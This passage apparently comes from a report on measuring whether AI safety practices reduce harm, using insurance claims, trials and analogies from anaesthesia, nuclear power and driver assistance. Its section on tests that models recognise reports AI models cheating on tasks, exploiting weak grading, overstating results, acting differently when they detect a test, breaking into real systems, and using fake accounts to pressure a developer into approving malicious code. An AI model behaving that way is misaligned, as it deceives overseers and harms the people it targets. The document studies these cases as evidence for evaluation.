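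Matching makes the same assumption as regression, but companies with no counterpart are easier to spot because the analyst can't find pairs for them. A poor rule for choosing the comparison group can still distort the result. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, describes a British inquiry into deaths after surgery that used each surgeon's first operation of the day for comparison. The investigators realised only later that many surgeons schedule their simpler cases early.

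A before-and-after comparison with an untreated group can account for unmeasured differences between the groups, as long as those differences stay constant. Srivastava and Sah propose comparing jurisdictions, since some may require human involvement in AI decisions earlier than others. Suppose one country introduces such a rule for AI lending, and incidents there fall from 6 to 3 per million decisions. In a neighbouring country without the rule, they fall from 4 to 3 because lenders in both countries have moved to better models. If the better models alone would also have cut incidents by a quarter in the first country, we would expect a rate of 4.5 there without the rule, so the rate ratio for the rule is 3 / 4.5 = 0.67.

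This assumes that the two countries' rates would otherwise have changed in the same proportion. If they would have changed by the same amount instead, we would expect 5 incidents per million and the ratio would be 0.6. The assumption is doubtful if the two countries' rates were already moving apart before the rule. A rule that also makes lenders report incidents would reintroduce detection bias.

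A staggered roll-out repeats this comparison several times. An AI supplier might switch on an approval step for 1,000 customers in four batches of 250, three months apart. The analyst compares the batches that have the step with those still waiting for it, and a new model released halfway through affects both. The order of the batches must be unrelated to how their risk is changing. If the supplier starts with customers that have just had an incident, regression to the mean will make the approval step look more effective than it is. A fall in a batch's incidents before its switch-on date would also suggest that something other than the approval step is reducing them. The supplier can avoid most of these problems by drawing the order at random.

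Srivastava and Sah also suggest using rules that require human review above a threshold. If a bank reviews every payment of $10,000 or more, payments of $9,900 and $10,100 should otherwise be much alike, so an analyst can compare losses just below and just above the threshold. The comparison fails if forgers know the rule and send invoices for $9,900. An unusual number of payments just under $10,000 would be a sign of this.

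An insurer usually can't force a random half of its clients to use human approval, but it can offer them free help setting it up. Suppose it makes the offer to a random 10,000 of its 20,000 clients, and 60% of them adopt approval, compared with 20% of the others. If 4.2% of the clients with the offer and 5% of those without it have an incident, the offer prevented 0.8 incidents per 100 clients. Only 40 in every 100 clients adopted approval because of the offer, so among those clients approval prevented about 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 incidents per 100.

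The analyst has to compare all the clients that were offered the insurer's help, including those that turned it down, with all those that weren't, because the clients that accept are probably more careful. The calculation also assumes that the help reduces incidents only by getting clients to use approval. If the insurer's engineers also tighten the agent's permissions, the analyst will wrongly attribute the effect of that change to approval. A fall in incidents that approval couldn't have prevented would suggest this. If the offer hardly changes how many clients use approval, the method can't give a useful answer.

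A randomised trial inside one company is stronger still, because the company can control who gets the practice. A bank could randomly choose which of its AI agent's payments a person checks and which get only an automated check. With enough payments, the two groups will be alike in everything except the type of check. The practice is also the same throughout the trial, whereas it can vary between companies. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour contrast security controls, which every firm sets up differently, with vaccines, which come in consistent doses.

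A trial like this assumes that what happens to one payment doesn't affect another. An approver who spots a forged invoice may block the supplier, which also protects payments that no person reviews and makes approval look less useful than it is. Assigning whole suppliers to each half would fix this. If the average payment differs a lot between the halves, or staff keep moving worrying payments into the half with human review, the randomisation has failed. A result from one bank also may not apply to a law firm.

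### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Most data on AI practices will probably allow only regression or matching, so some confounders will remain unmeasured. The E-value shows how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain a result entirely. Srivastava and Sah give the formula, in which RR is the ratio of the two groups' risks, turned over if necessary so that it is above 1:

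$$\text{E-value} = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

Marsh McLennan's ratio for full multi-factor authentication was 1.44, so the E-value is 1.44 + √(1.44 × 0.44), or about 2.2. A hidden trait could account for the whole result if it made a claim 2.2 times as likely and was 2.2 times as common among firms without full authentication. A trait with one of these ratios somewhat lower would still be enough if the other were higher.

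Confounders of this size are easy to imagine. In the invented example of the useless certificate, bad management tripled the risk and was 3.5 times as common among companies without the certificate. In Marsh McLennan's data, educational organisations had 2.7 times the incident rate of manufacturers, so industry alone might explain a good part of the 1.44.

The ratio for hardening was 5.58, and its E-value is about 10.6. It is hard to think of one trait that makes a claim more than ten times as likely. A combination of weaknesses, such as slow patching and a lack of monitoring, might well be ten times as common among firms without hardening, but it would still have to raise the risk of a claim more than tenfold.

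The E-value doesn't account for small samples. The 5.58 depends on the 4% of firms without hardening, and the formula gives 10.6 whether that 4% is ten firms or ten thousand. A common precaution is to apply the formula to the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. If the study had 1,000 firms, that end would be about 3.7 and its E-value 6.9. If the interval includes 1, chance alone could explain the result, even if the E-value for the central estimate is large. The E-value also doesn't account for detection bias or false answers on a questionnaire.

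### Claims reviews and a randomised trial in anaesthesia

In the 1980s, anaesthetists had detailed reviews of cases that went wrong, the kind of evidence that AI researchers are now collecting. For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (Tinker, Dull and colleagues, 1989), anaesthetists reviewed 1,175 closed malpractice claims from 17 insurers. They judged that additional monitors could have prevented 31.5% of the injuries, and that an oximeter together with a capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, could have prevented 93% of those. The typical preventable case was a death, and payments in preventable cases were 11 times as high as in the others.

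Like IBM's study of AI breaches, this review had no comparison group, and the reviewers knew how each case had ended. Cooper reports an experiment on whether knowing the outcome affects reviewers' judgement. Researchers wrote a second version of each of 21 claims, changing a permanent injury to a temporary one or the reverse. The 112 reviewers saw only one version of each case, and were much more likely to call the care inappropriate when the injury was permanent. In a related study, reviewers often disagreed about whether a monitor would have prevented an injury. The judgement that 40 of 52 AI incidents were fully preventable could have the same weaknesses.

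A trial in Denmark then tested the oximeter directly. Researchers randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have one or not, mostly by assigning whole operating theatres. Staff acted on the readings; according to Pedersen and colleagues, 13.3% of patients with an oximeter left the recovery room with an order for extra oxygen, compared with 3.5% of those without one. But 10% of patients with an oximeter had a complication after surgery, compared with 9.4% of those without, and 1.1% died in hospital, compared with 1.0%.

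The difference in complications is small enough to be due to chance. The figures imply a rate ratio of about 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.98 to 1.16, so a large fall in complications is very unlikely. One encouraging result was that staff detected a shortage of blood to the heart during surgery in 12 patients with an oximeter and 26 without. Cooper's account reverses this result. With so many outcomes to compare, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

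The most serious reply is that the trial was too small to show an effect on the rarest and worst outcomes. Only seven deaths were possibly related to anaesthesia, three among patients monitored with an oximeter and four among those without one. Jakob Trier-Moller, who presented the trial at the meeting Cooper describes, estimated that a trial would need 500,000 patients to study heart attacks properly and at least a million to study deaths to which anaesthesia contributed.

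This reply also shows how the claims review and the trial could both be right. Many malpractice claims involve rare disasters, such as a misplaced breathing tube, while most complications after surgery have other causes. An oximeter might prevent a good share of these disasters and hardly change the total number of complications. The trial does count against the broader hope that catching moderately low oxygen early would make surgery safer for patients in general.

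Some doctors might have learned from the oximeter and taken better care of patients without one, which would hide a benefit. Trier-Moller checked for this and found that rates of events and oxygen treatment stayed stable in both groups throughout the trial. The standard of care in Denmark was also high, and oximeters might help more where it is lower. But *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* notes that no trial has been large enough to detect an effect on deaths, and that other changes over time confound the before-and-after studies.

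The anaesthetists themselves were more positive, with 18% saying an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event and 80% saying they felt more secure with one. They may be right about individual cases, but they couldn't see what would have happened to those patients without an oximeter.

Hospital records didn't settle the question either. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, by Islam and Auerbach, describes a study of nine Harvard hospitals that introduced monitoring standards in 1985. Anaesthesia alone caused 11 major accidents in over a million operations there between 1976 and 1988, and only one came after the standards were introduced. But about a quarter of the period followed their introduction, so if the accident rate had not changed, we would expect two or three accidents in that quarter, with about a 20% chance of one or none. Anaesthetists' training and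 drugs were also improving.

American anaesthetists adopted the standards almost universally anyway, largely because monitoring seemed obviously sensible. That was reasonable for the oximeter, which is cheap to run, carries little risk and has a clear way of preventing a rare death. The argument is weaker for a practice such as human approval of every action, which takes a lot of staff time and can lead approvers to stop paying attention.

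Pedersen and colleagues found no trials of the oximeter published after 2006. They doubt that anyone will run another large trial, because many anaesthetists now refuse to work without one. Randomising an AI safety practice will likewise be much easier before insurers or regulators require it.

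## How much data is enough when harms are rare, shared and changing

The Danish oximeter trial had 20,802 patients and was still far too small to show whether the device prevents deaths. Comparisons of AI safety practices will have the same problem when the harm is rare. The number of organisations needed depends on how often incidents happen and how much the practice reduces them, and an analyst can work it out before collecting data.

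### Counting deployers

Suppose 2% of deployers have an incident each year without human approval and 1% have one with it. A standard formula gives the number of organisations needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). In this case n is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

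| Share with an incident, without and with the practice | Organisations in each group | Expected incidents in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 60 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 69 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 71 |
| 2% and 1.74% | 42,600 | 1,593 |

The number of incidents matters more than the number of organisations. Detecting a halving takes 60 to 70 incidents in total, whether they come from 400 organisations or 47,000. Detecting smaller effects takes far more. The last row shows a 13% reduction, the benefit Marsh McLennan found for firms that rehearse their response to a breach.

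These figures assume two groups of equal size. If 96% of deployers had a practice, as with hardening in Marsh McLennan's data, an analyst would need about 39,000 deployers in total, instead of 4,600, to detect a drop from 2% to 1%.

A study that is too small can also overstate a practice's benefit when it does detect one. With 500 deployers in each group, the analyst has only about a one in four chance of detecting that a practice halves incidents. To be significant at the 5% level, the result would have to be something like 12 incidents against 4, which would suggest that the practice prevents two-thirds of incidents when it really prevents half.

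An insurer with 5,000 similar clients, half of them using human approval, could tell in about a year whether approval halves a fairly common kind of loss. It could not detect a modest benefit, or tell whether approval halves a loss that happens to one client in 500. Three years of records would cut the number of clients needed to test the fairly common loss to about 770 in each group, but only if the practice, the AI systems and the threats stayed the same throughout.

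### Developers without a catastrophe

For developers the arithmetic is much worse. If five frontier developers operate for three years and none causes a catastrophe, we have 15 developer-years without an event. Even if each developer had an 18% risk every year, there would be a 5% chance of such a record. The 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is therefore

$$1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

The true risk could be far lower, since a risk of one in a million would also fit the same record. But the five developers would have to go about 60 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

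Comparing practices is even harder. If three of the developers require two people to approve any copying of model weights and the other two don't, the upper bounds are 28% and 39%, and the rate ratio is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Even a few more years of outcome data won't show which of the developers' practices prevent catastrophes.

Even the 18% is optimistic, because the calculation treats the 15 developer-years as independent and equally dangerous. Developers use similar methods and face many of the same attackers, and models in the third year can probably do more damage than those in the first.

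Nuclear power had a longer record, but it too left the risk of a catastrophe uncertain. If the risk were one in 300 per reactor-year, there would still be a 19% chance of getting through 500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. Yet Wood, in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, notes that some analysts took such a record to mean a risk of at most one in 500.

### Deployers that share a model

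The 2,300 deployers in each group also need to be independent of one another, but deployers that use the same model are not. Zhu points out that reuse of a model can turn a seemingly local risk into losses at many policyholders at once.

Statisticians measure the damage with the design effect, in which m is the number of deployers that share a model and ρ is the correlation between them:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

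Even a small correlation between incidents at deployers using the same model can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose 2% of deployers have an incident each year and the correlation is 0.01. An incident at one deployer then raises the chance of an incident at another on the same model from 2% to about 3%. If 2,500 deployers use five models, with 500 on each, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99. The 2,500 deployers therefore provide as much information about the incident rate as about 417 independent ones.

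Adding more deployers per model hardly helps. With 5,000 deployers on each of five models, all 25,000 would provide about as much information as 490 independent deployers, and adding more could never raise that figure above 500. Including more models would help, but a few suppliers dominate the market.

The full penalty applies to a practice that comes with the model, such as a supplier's misuse filter, because the analyst is then in effect comparing five models. The penalty is much smaller for a practice that varies among users of the same model. Suppose a fault in one model causes bad payments at 30 of 250 deployers without human approval and at 15 of 250 with it. The fault hit both groups, so the comparison is fair, and the 45 incidents are good evidence that approval catches half of that kind of bad payment. But the next fault may produce payments that look normal to an approver, so the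 analyst needs data on several different faults as well as many claims. Insurers could help by recording which claims share a cause.

Shared causes can also come from outside the industry. Cyber insurers' losses rose sharply relative to premiums in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, partly because the sudden move to remote work left gaps that IT departments were unprepared for. A firm that adopted a new control in late 2019 might well have had more attacks afterwards, even if the control was good.

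### Models that change before the claims arrive

Collecting claims for longer gives an analyst more incidents, but more of them come from systems no longer in use. Trout accepts that actuaries' usual models, which assume that past losses predict future ones, may fail when the technology changes this quickly.

Findings about AI models can go out of date very quickly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that a new Anthropic model cheated much less when told it was in a test. Four days earlier, the same researcher had published evidence that models often don't do this. Insurance claims can take years to settle, so findings based on them may be out of date before they are available.

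Attackers also change. Cyber insurers saw this when one criminal group's campaign against a single brand of device increased ransomware claims. If criminals learn to forge invoices that approvers accept, evidence from last year's claims that human approval works well will be out of date, even at a bank that has changed nothing.

The US NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a government assessment of accident risks at nuclear plants, also cautioned against multiplying its risk per reactor by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000. Later reactors would differ from the ones it had studied, and would probably be safer. We can't be confident that newer AI models will be safer, because they may make fewer mistakes while deployers give them more authority.

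Actuaries have a method for weighing a little new data against a lot of old or related data, called credibility theory. A common version is

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{new rate} + (1 - Z) \times \text{old rate}, \qquad Z = \frac{n}{n + k}$$

Here n is the number of policy-years in the new data, and k depends on how much rates have differed between earlier models. The less those rates differed, the larger k is and the more weight the old data get.

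Suppose 2% of deployers using older models had an incident each year, and 40 (4%) of the first 1,000 deployers to use a new model for a year had one. If rates typically varied by about 0.2 percentage points from model to model, k is about 4,000. The weight on the new model's data, Z, is then 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,000) = 0.2, and the estimated rate is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.4%. If rates typically varied by 0.9 points, k is about 250, Z is 0.8 and the estimate is 3.6%.

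An analyst can treat the effect of a practice in the same way. If human approval had a rate ratio of 0.5 with older models and sparse new data suggest 0.9, a weight of 0.2 on the new data gives 0.58. That is sensible if the 0.9 is mostly noise, but if approval has stopped working, the blended figure will overstate its benefit for a while. Credibility weighting also can't correct a comparison distorted by confounders, and with so few models, there are few past changes from which to estimate k.

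### Conditions for a substitute

When incidents are too rare or too old, analysts can measure something more common that is related to harm. But a practice that improves this measure may not reduce the harm itself. Oximeters, for example, reduced episodes of low oxygen but not complications after surgery.

A substitute measure such as near misses can stand in for harm only if the practice being judged reduces both. A correlation between them isn't enough, because busier deployers will have more near misses and more incidents.

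| Substitute | Condition | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | A practice that makes near misses rarer makes incidents rarer too | Track both at deployers that adopt the practice and at similar ones that don't |
| Internal incidents at a developer | A practice that works inside the company also works in customers' hands | Introduce the practice in stages, and compare its effect on internal and customer incidents |
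| Red-team and other test results | A practice that improves results also reduces incidents in use | Assign the practice at random, test both groups, then count their incidents over the next year |
| Expert scenarios | Experts can predict how much a practice reduces harm | Ask them to predict its effect on common harms, then measure that effect |

These checks only work for harms that happen often enough to be counted. A substitute that passes the checks for mistaken payments may still fail for catastrophes, so the argument that a practice reduces the worst harms will always rest partly on understanding how the practice works.

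### Near misses and internal incidents

Srivastava and Sah split the expected loss from an AI system's decision into three factors: the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average cost of that harm. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, 5% of the wrong payments go out, and each of those costs $20,000. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $1 per payment.

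A model that makes half as many errors cuts the loss from $1 to 50 cents if nothing else changes. But if approvers see fewer errors and become less careful, so that 10% of wrong payments go out, the loss returns to $1. A count of the agent's errors would still show a large improvement. It would show no benefit from human approval, because approval changes how often errors do damage without changing how often the agent makes them.

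Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. They divide the loss by an assumed maximum of $500 million and an assumed 90% chance that a failure leads to harm, and conclude that the failure had a 98% chance of happening. But the size of a single loss doesn't show how likely it was. Estimating any of the formula's three factors requires data on many decisions, including those that went well.

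Near misses are more common than incidents. If 20% of deployers have one each year, 200 deployers in each group would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. But good approvers turn incidents into near misses, so the count of blocked payments may rise when approval is working.

The seriousness of incidents matters as well as their number. The NRC has long studied near misses at reactors, and it estimates the chance that each one would have damaged the reactor's core. Taylor (1992), in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, reported that the sum of these chances fell substantially after the 1970s. The most dangerous near misses had disappeared, but the mildest kept happening at a fairly constant rate, so a count of only the mild ones would have missed the improvement.

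There were so few serious events that small numbers were again a problem, because a single event could dominate a year's total. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant made up 93% of the total for 1975, and the accident at Three Mile Island made up nearly all of the 1979 total, although analysts had identified 34 events that year.

AI developers have begun to publish internal incidents along with some measure of exposure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The company discovered the fourth later, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

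That gives one incident per 120 million transcripts, or one per 47,000 if we count only the first search and its three incidents. The second rate is about 2,500 times the first, mainly because the wider search included vast amounts of work that gave the model little opportunity to break into anything.

All four incidents also had a common cause. One outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet, while the models had been told they were in a simulation. For judging a practice, the incidents are therefore closer to one event than to four. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of released versions, so the incidents can't show whether those safeguards work. They are very good evidence for the more basic practice of checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet.

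### Tests that models recognise

Developers can run thousands of tests in a day, so they rarely have too few events, but a model may recognise a test and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights and found that all of them distinguish internally between evaluation and ordinary use.

A model that can detect when it is being tested can appear either safer or less safe than it is in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this ability, explains that a model might behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no consequences.

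In peralice's experiment, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that gave it the opportunity. When one sentence was added at the start, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick and tentative study of one task, but the added sentence appeared to reduce cheating by Fable 5.2 as much as a safety practice with a rate ratio of 0.2 would.

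On the researcher's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 about 30%. But the two models seemed to exploit weak grading and overstate their results about equally often on tasks that were not obvious traps. Comparing only the benchmark scores would have made Anthropic's newer training look much more effective than it was.

Developers don't yet publish enough to correct for models' awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

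In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and AISI later agreed that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why. Improved training, which is a safety practice, may explain the change, or the newer models may have recognised the test.

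Bad test results remain informative even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model in real use can wrongly conclude that it is in a simulation and do the same damage.

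Test results are also more trustworthy for practices that don't rely on the model's cooperation. A payment cap of $50,000 blocks a $1 million transfer whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. Test results are most doubtful for honesty training, because the behaviour it changes may differ outside the test.

### Expert scenarios

For catastrophes that have never happened, the remaining option is to ask experts. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI. They report that most insurers have had to take part since 2017, that at least 90% respond, and that the whole terrorism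 insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

The exercise estimates what a catastrophe would cost, but not how likely it is or what would prevent it. The Treasury could better estimate the value of a practice by asking experts about the same scenario with and without that practice. For example, it could describe an attempt to steal a model's weights, first at a developer where one engineer can copy them alone and then at one where two people must approve the copying. The difference between the answers would still be opinion, but other experts could examine and challenge it.

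Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to keep insurers' answers realistic. That is plausible for the cost of a destroyed building, which insurers know well. It is less plausible for the effect of an AI safety practice, because insurers have no claims to learn from. An insurer also doesn't lose money if its answer to a hypothetical question is wrong.

The main benefit may be getting people to consider a threat at all. Trout finds that insurers have priced catastrophic risks fairly well when they recognised them and very badly when they didn't. Before the September 2001 attacks, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra cost.

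### What the nuclear estimate shows

As Trout argues, nuclear insurers' estimate of one serious incident in 400 reactor-years was probably closer to the truth than the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of one core melt in 20,000, although the two estimates are less directly comparable than they seem.

Analysts inferred the figure of one in 400 from premiums; no insurer announced it. Wood describes a simple version of the method from 1973. Insurers charged $1,000 for each extra $1 million of cover at the top of the range, and 58% of premiums were available to pay losses. They would therefore break even if the probability of an accident that large were $580 / $1,000,000, or about one in 1,700 reactor-years. The calculation assumes that insurers made no unusual profit and charged nothing extra for an unfamiliar risk.

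The figure Trout cites comes from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), which gives extremes of one in 750 and one in 200. These estimates are based on 1981 premiums, which insurers set after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, so the insurers had already seen the kind of accident whose frequency they were estimating. Chernick and colleagues also warn that the official figure isn't strictly comparable, because some accidents that cost insurers a great deal don't involve a core melt.

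Wood offers a fairer test, using premiums set before the Three Mile Island accident and comparing risk estimates for damage of the same size. The accident led to $25 million in damage claims. The official study implied an accident of that size once in 33,000 reactor-years, while the premiums implied one in about 1,060. The accident happened after roughly 500 reactor-years. The chance of one by then was 1.5% under the official estimate and about 38% under the insurers'. One accident can't settle the true rate, but this one is strong evidence against the official estimate.

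Near-miss data didn't settle the question either. A study that the NRC (1982) circulated estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years, which would support the insurers. Three events contributed heavily to that estimate. INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, replied that it was thirty times too high (NRC, 1983). Dividing by thirty gives one accident every 6,700 to 18,000 reactor-years, much nearer the official figure. But INPO had added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the near misses from those years, and had assumed that repairs after Three Mile Island would work. Ten years later, Taylor still described the absolute level of risk as very uncertain.

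The premiums also contained little information about the worst accidents. In 1973, insurers offered at most $95 million of cover for a plant, so they had no reason to work out how likely a $10 billion disaster was. AI insurers that cap or withdraw their cover will have equally little reason to study catastrophes.

Even a perfect estimate of the industry's risk would not have shown which practices reduced it. According to Chernick and colleagues, liability premiums seemed to vary between plants mainly with their size and the number of people living nearby. Those factors have more to do with the cost of an accident than with how well operators prevent one. Insurers also inspected plants and added surcharges, and Trout reports that their ratings agreed with those of the regulator and INPO. This suggests the inspectors were looking for similar things, but there were too few accidents to check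 whether highly rated plants had fewer of them.

After Three Mile Island, US plants made many changes at once. They improved their backup cooling systems, redesigned control rooms, rewrote emergency procedures and trained operators on simulators, while INPO sent teams to evaluate each plant. Taylor reports that the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators became between 5 and 100 times more reliable, and that it plays a key role in most of the accident sequences that could damage a core. This is strong evidence that the improvement reduced risk, and it comes from measuring a component rather than counting accidents. But the NRC's staff accepted that they could not prove what had caused the overall fall in dangerous near misses, or measure how much the regulator, INPO and the plants had each contributed.

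## Automated driving, where claims data have judged an AI system

Nuclear plants have had too few accidents to show which practices prevent them, but cars crash often. Almost every US state also requires drivers to carry insurance, so insurers' records include most of the cars that didn't crash. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) uses those records to test vehicle features one at a time. Its claims data come from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the US, according to its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024). The car insurers that fund both institutes gain when crashes fall and don't sell the features, so they have less reason than a carmaker to exaggerate the benefits.

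### How the institute tests a feature

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect that a car is about to hit something, and brakes if the driver doesn't. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) compares claims for Mazdas with and without this feature. The study covers 11.3 million insured vehicle-years of exposure. One vehicle-year can be one car insured for a year or two cars insured for six months each.

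Mazda gave HLDI the identification numbers of the cars that had each feature. This is a much better record than a questionnaire, because no driver has to know or remember what is installed. The comparison group, cars without any front crash prevention, was also large. It made up about 40% of the exposure, whereas only 4% of the firms in Marsh McLennan's study lacked hardening.

People who buy well-equipped cars may be safer drivers or live in quieter places. HLDI therefore uses regression to adjust for factors including the car's model and model year, the calendar year, the state, registered vehicles per square mile, and the driver's age group, gender and marital status. After these adjustments, cars with basic emergency braking had 2.6% fewer collision claims.

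Collision insurance pays for damage to the driver's own car. Property damage liability insurance pays when an at-fault driver damages somebody else's property, for example by running into the car in front. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that the effect was much larger on property damage liability claims than on collision claims.

| Feature | Property damage liability claims | Bodily injury liability claims |
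|---|---|---|
| Basic emergency braking with collision warning | 13% fewer | 9% fewer |
| Largest bundle, including emergency braking in reverse | 39% fewer | 21% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Blind spot detection with a warning of cross traffic behind | Nearly 10% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Traffic sign recognition | No significant benefit | No significant benefit |

Emergency braking stops a car from hitting the one in front, so it should mostly reduce liability claims, and it did. If the reduction came from more careful owners instead, we would expect collision claims to have fallen more too.

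The 21% fall in injury claims could be due to chance, even though it is larger than the 9% above it. Injury claims are rarer than damage claims, and the largest bundle made up only 2% of the exposure, or about 225,000 vehicle-years.

Mazda sells many features together, which limits what HLDI can learn about each. Nearly every car whose emergency braking detected pedestrians also had adaptive cruise control, lane departure prevention and automatic high beams, so HLDI excluded the few exceptions and estimated the effects of six bundles. The bundle that added a drowsiness alert did no better than the one without it, perhaps because the alert works only on marked roads at higher speeds. But the bigger bundles also came with newer versions of the older features, so the difference between two bundles isn't always the effect of the added feature.

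Most of the features raised the average cost of a claim, because they mainly prevent low-speed, cheap crashes and their sensors are expensive to replace in the crashes that still happen. But total property damage liability losses per vehicle-year fell with every bundle and every separate feature except traffic sign recognition.

### A feature that had not been shown to work

Partial automation keeps a car in the centre of its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. It might prevent crashes by keeping cars out of dangerous situations, or cause them by letting drivers' attention wander.

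HLDI's claims data showed a benefit from emergency braking but none from partial automation. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer property damage liability claims. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMWs and Minis with warning and braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

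Claims data alone can't show whether partial automation prevents crashes, because they don't record whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. Drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways, so the many low-speed bumps on other roads could hide a benefit. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports from 17 states and looked only at the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent.

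Nissan Rogues with warning, braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without crash avoidance features, and those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. The rate ratio between the two equipped groups is 0.38 / 0.46 = 0.83, so at first ProPILOT Assist seemed to prevent about a sixth of the remaining crashes.

But the benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use ProPILOT Assist, and it was largest in the dark. Cicchino found that Nissan Rogues with the system were more likely to have good headlights, because Nissan sold better headlights in a premium package. She found this confounder by checking for a benefit where the system could hardly have caused one.

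David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concludes that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". His conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports, because the cars were five to eleven years old at the time, newer systems may be better, and neither institute could tell when drivers had the system on. The studies do establish that emergency braking reduces crashes. Nobody had shown the same for partial automation, even though it came in the same cars and carmakers also sold it as driver assistance.

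### The Waymo and Swiss Re comparison

In a study published in December 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless robotaxis in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with a baseline for human drivers. Swiss Re supplied the baseline from more than 500,000 claims over about 200 billion miles. The study counted claims per mile because robotaxis are on the road most of the day, so a rate per vehicle-year would make them look unfairly bad.

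The 2026 actuarial paper *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises the reductions. The error ranges below are based on the number of Waymo's claims and assume the human baseline is exact.

| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's claims | 9 | 2 |
| Claims expected from human drivers over the same distance | About 78 | About 26 |
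| Reduction | 88% | 92% |
| 95% range for the reduction | 78% to 95% | 72% to 99% |
| Reduction compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, even with only two injury claims. The comparison with newer cars also shows that Waymo isn't just benefiting from features such as emergency braking that any new car might have.

Waymo had an interest in the result. Its employees worked on the study, and NBC Bay Area describes Swiss Re as Waymo's partner. Waymo's head of risk and insurance, Tilia Gode, told the station that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay them for many reasons besides responsibility. The bias could make Waymo look better or worse. Its cameras record every crash, which probably helps it defeat doubtful claims, but some people may be quicker to claim against a rich company than against another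 driver.

### What newer crash studies add

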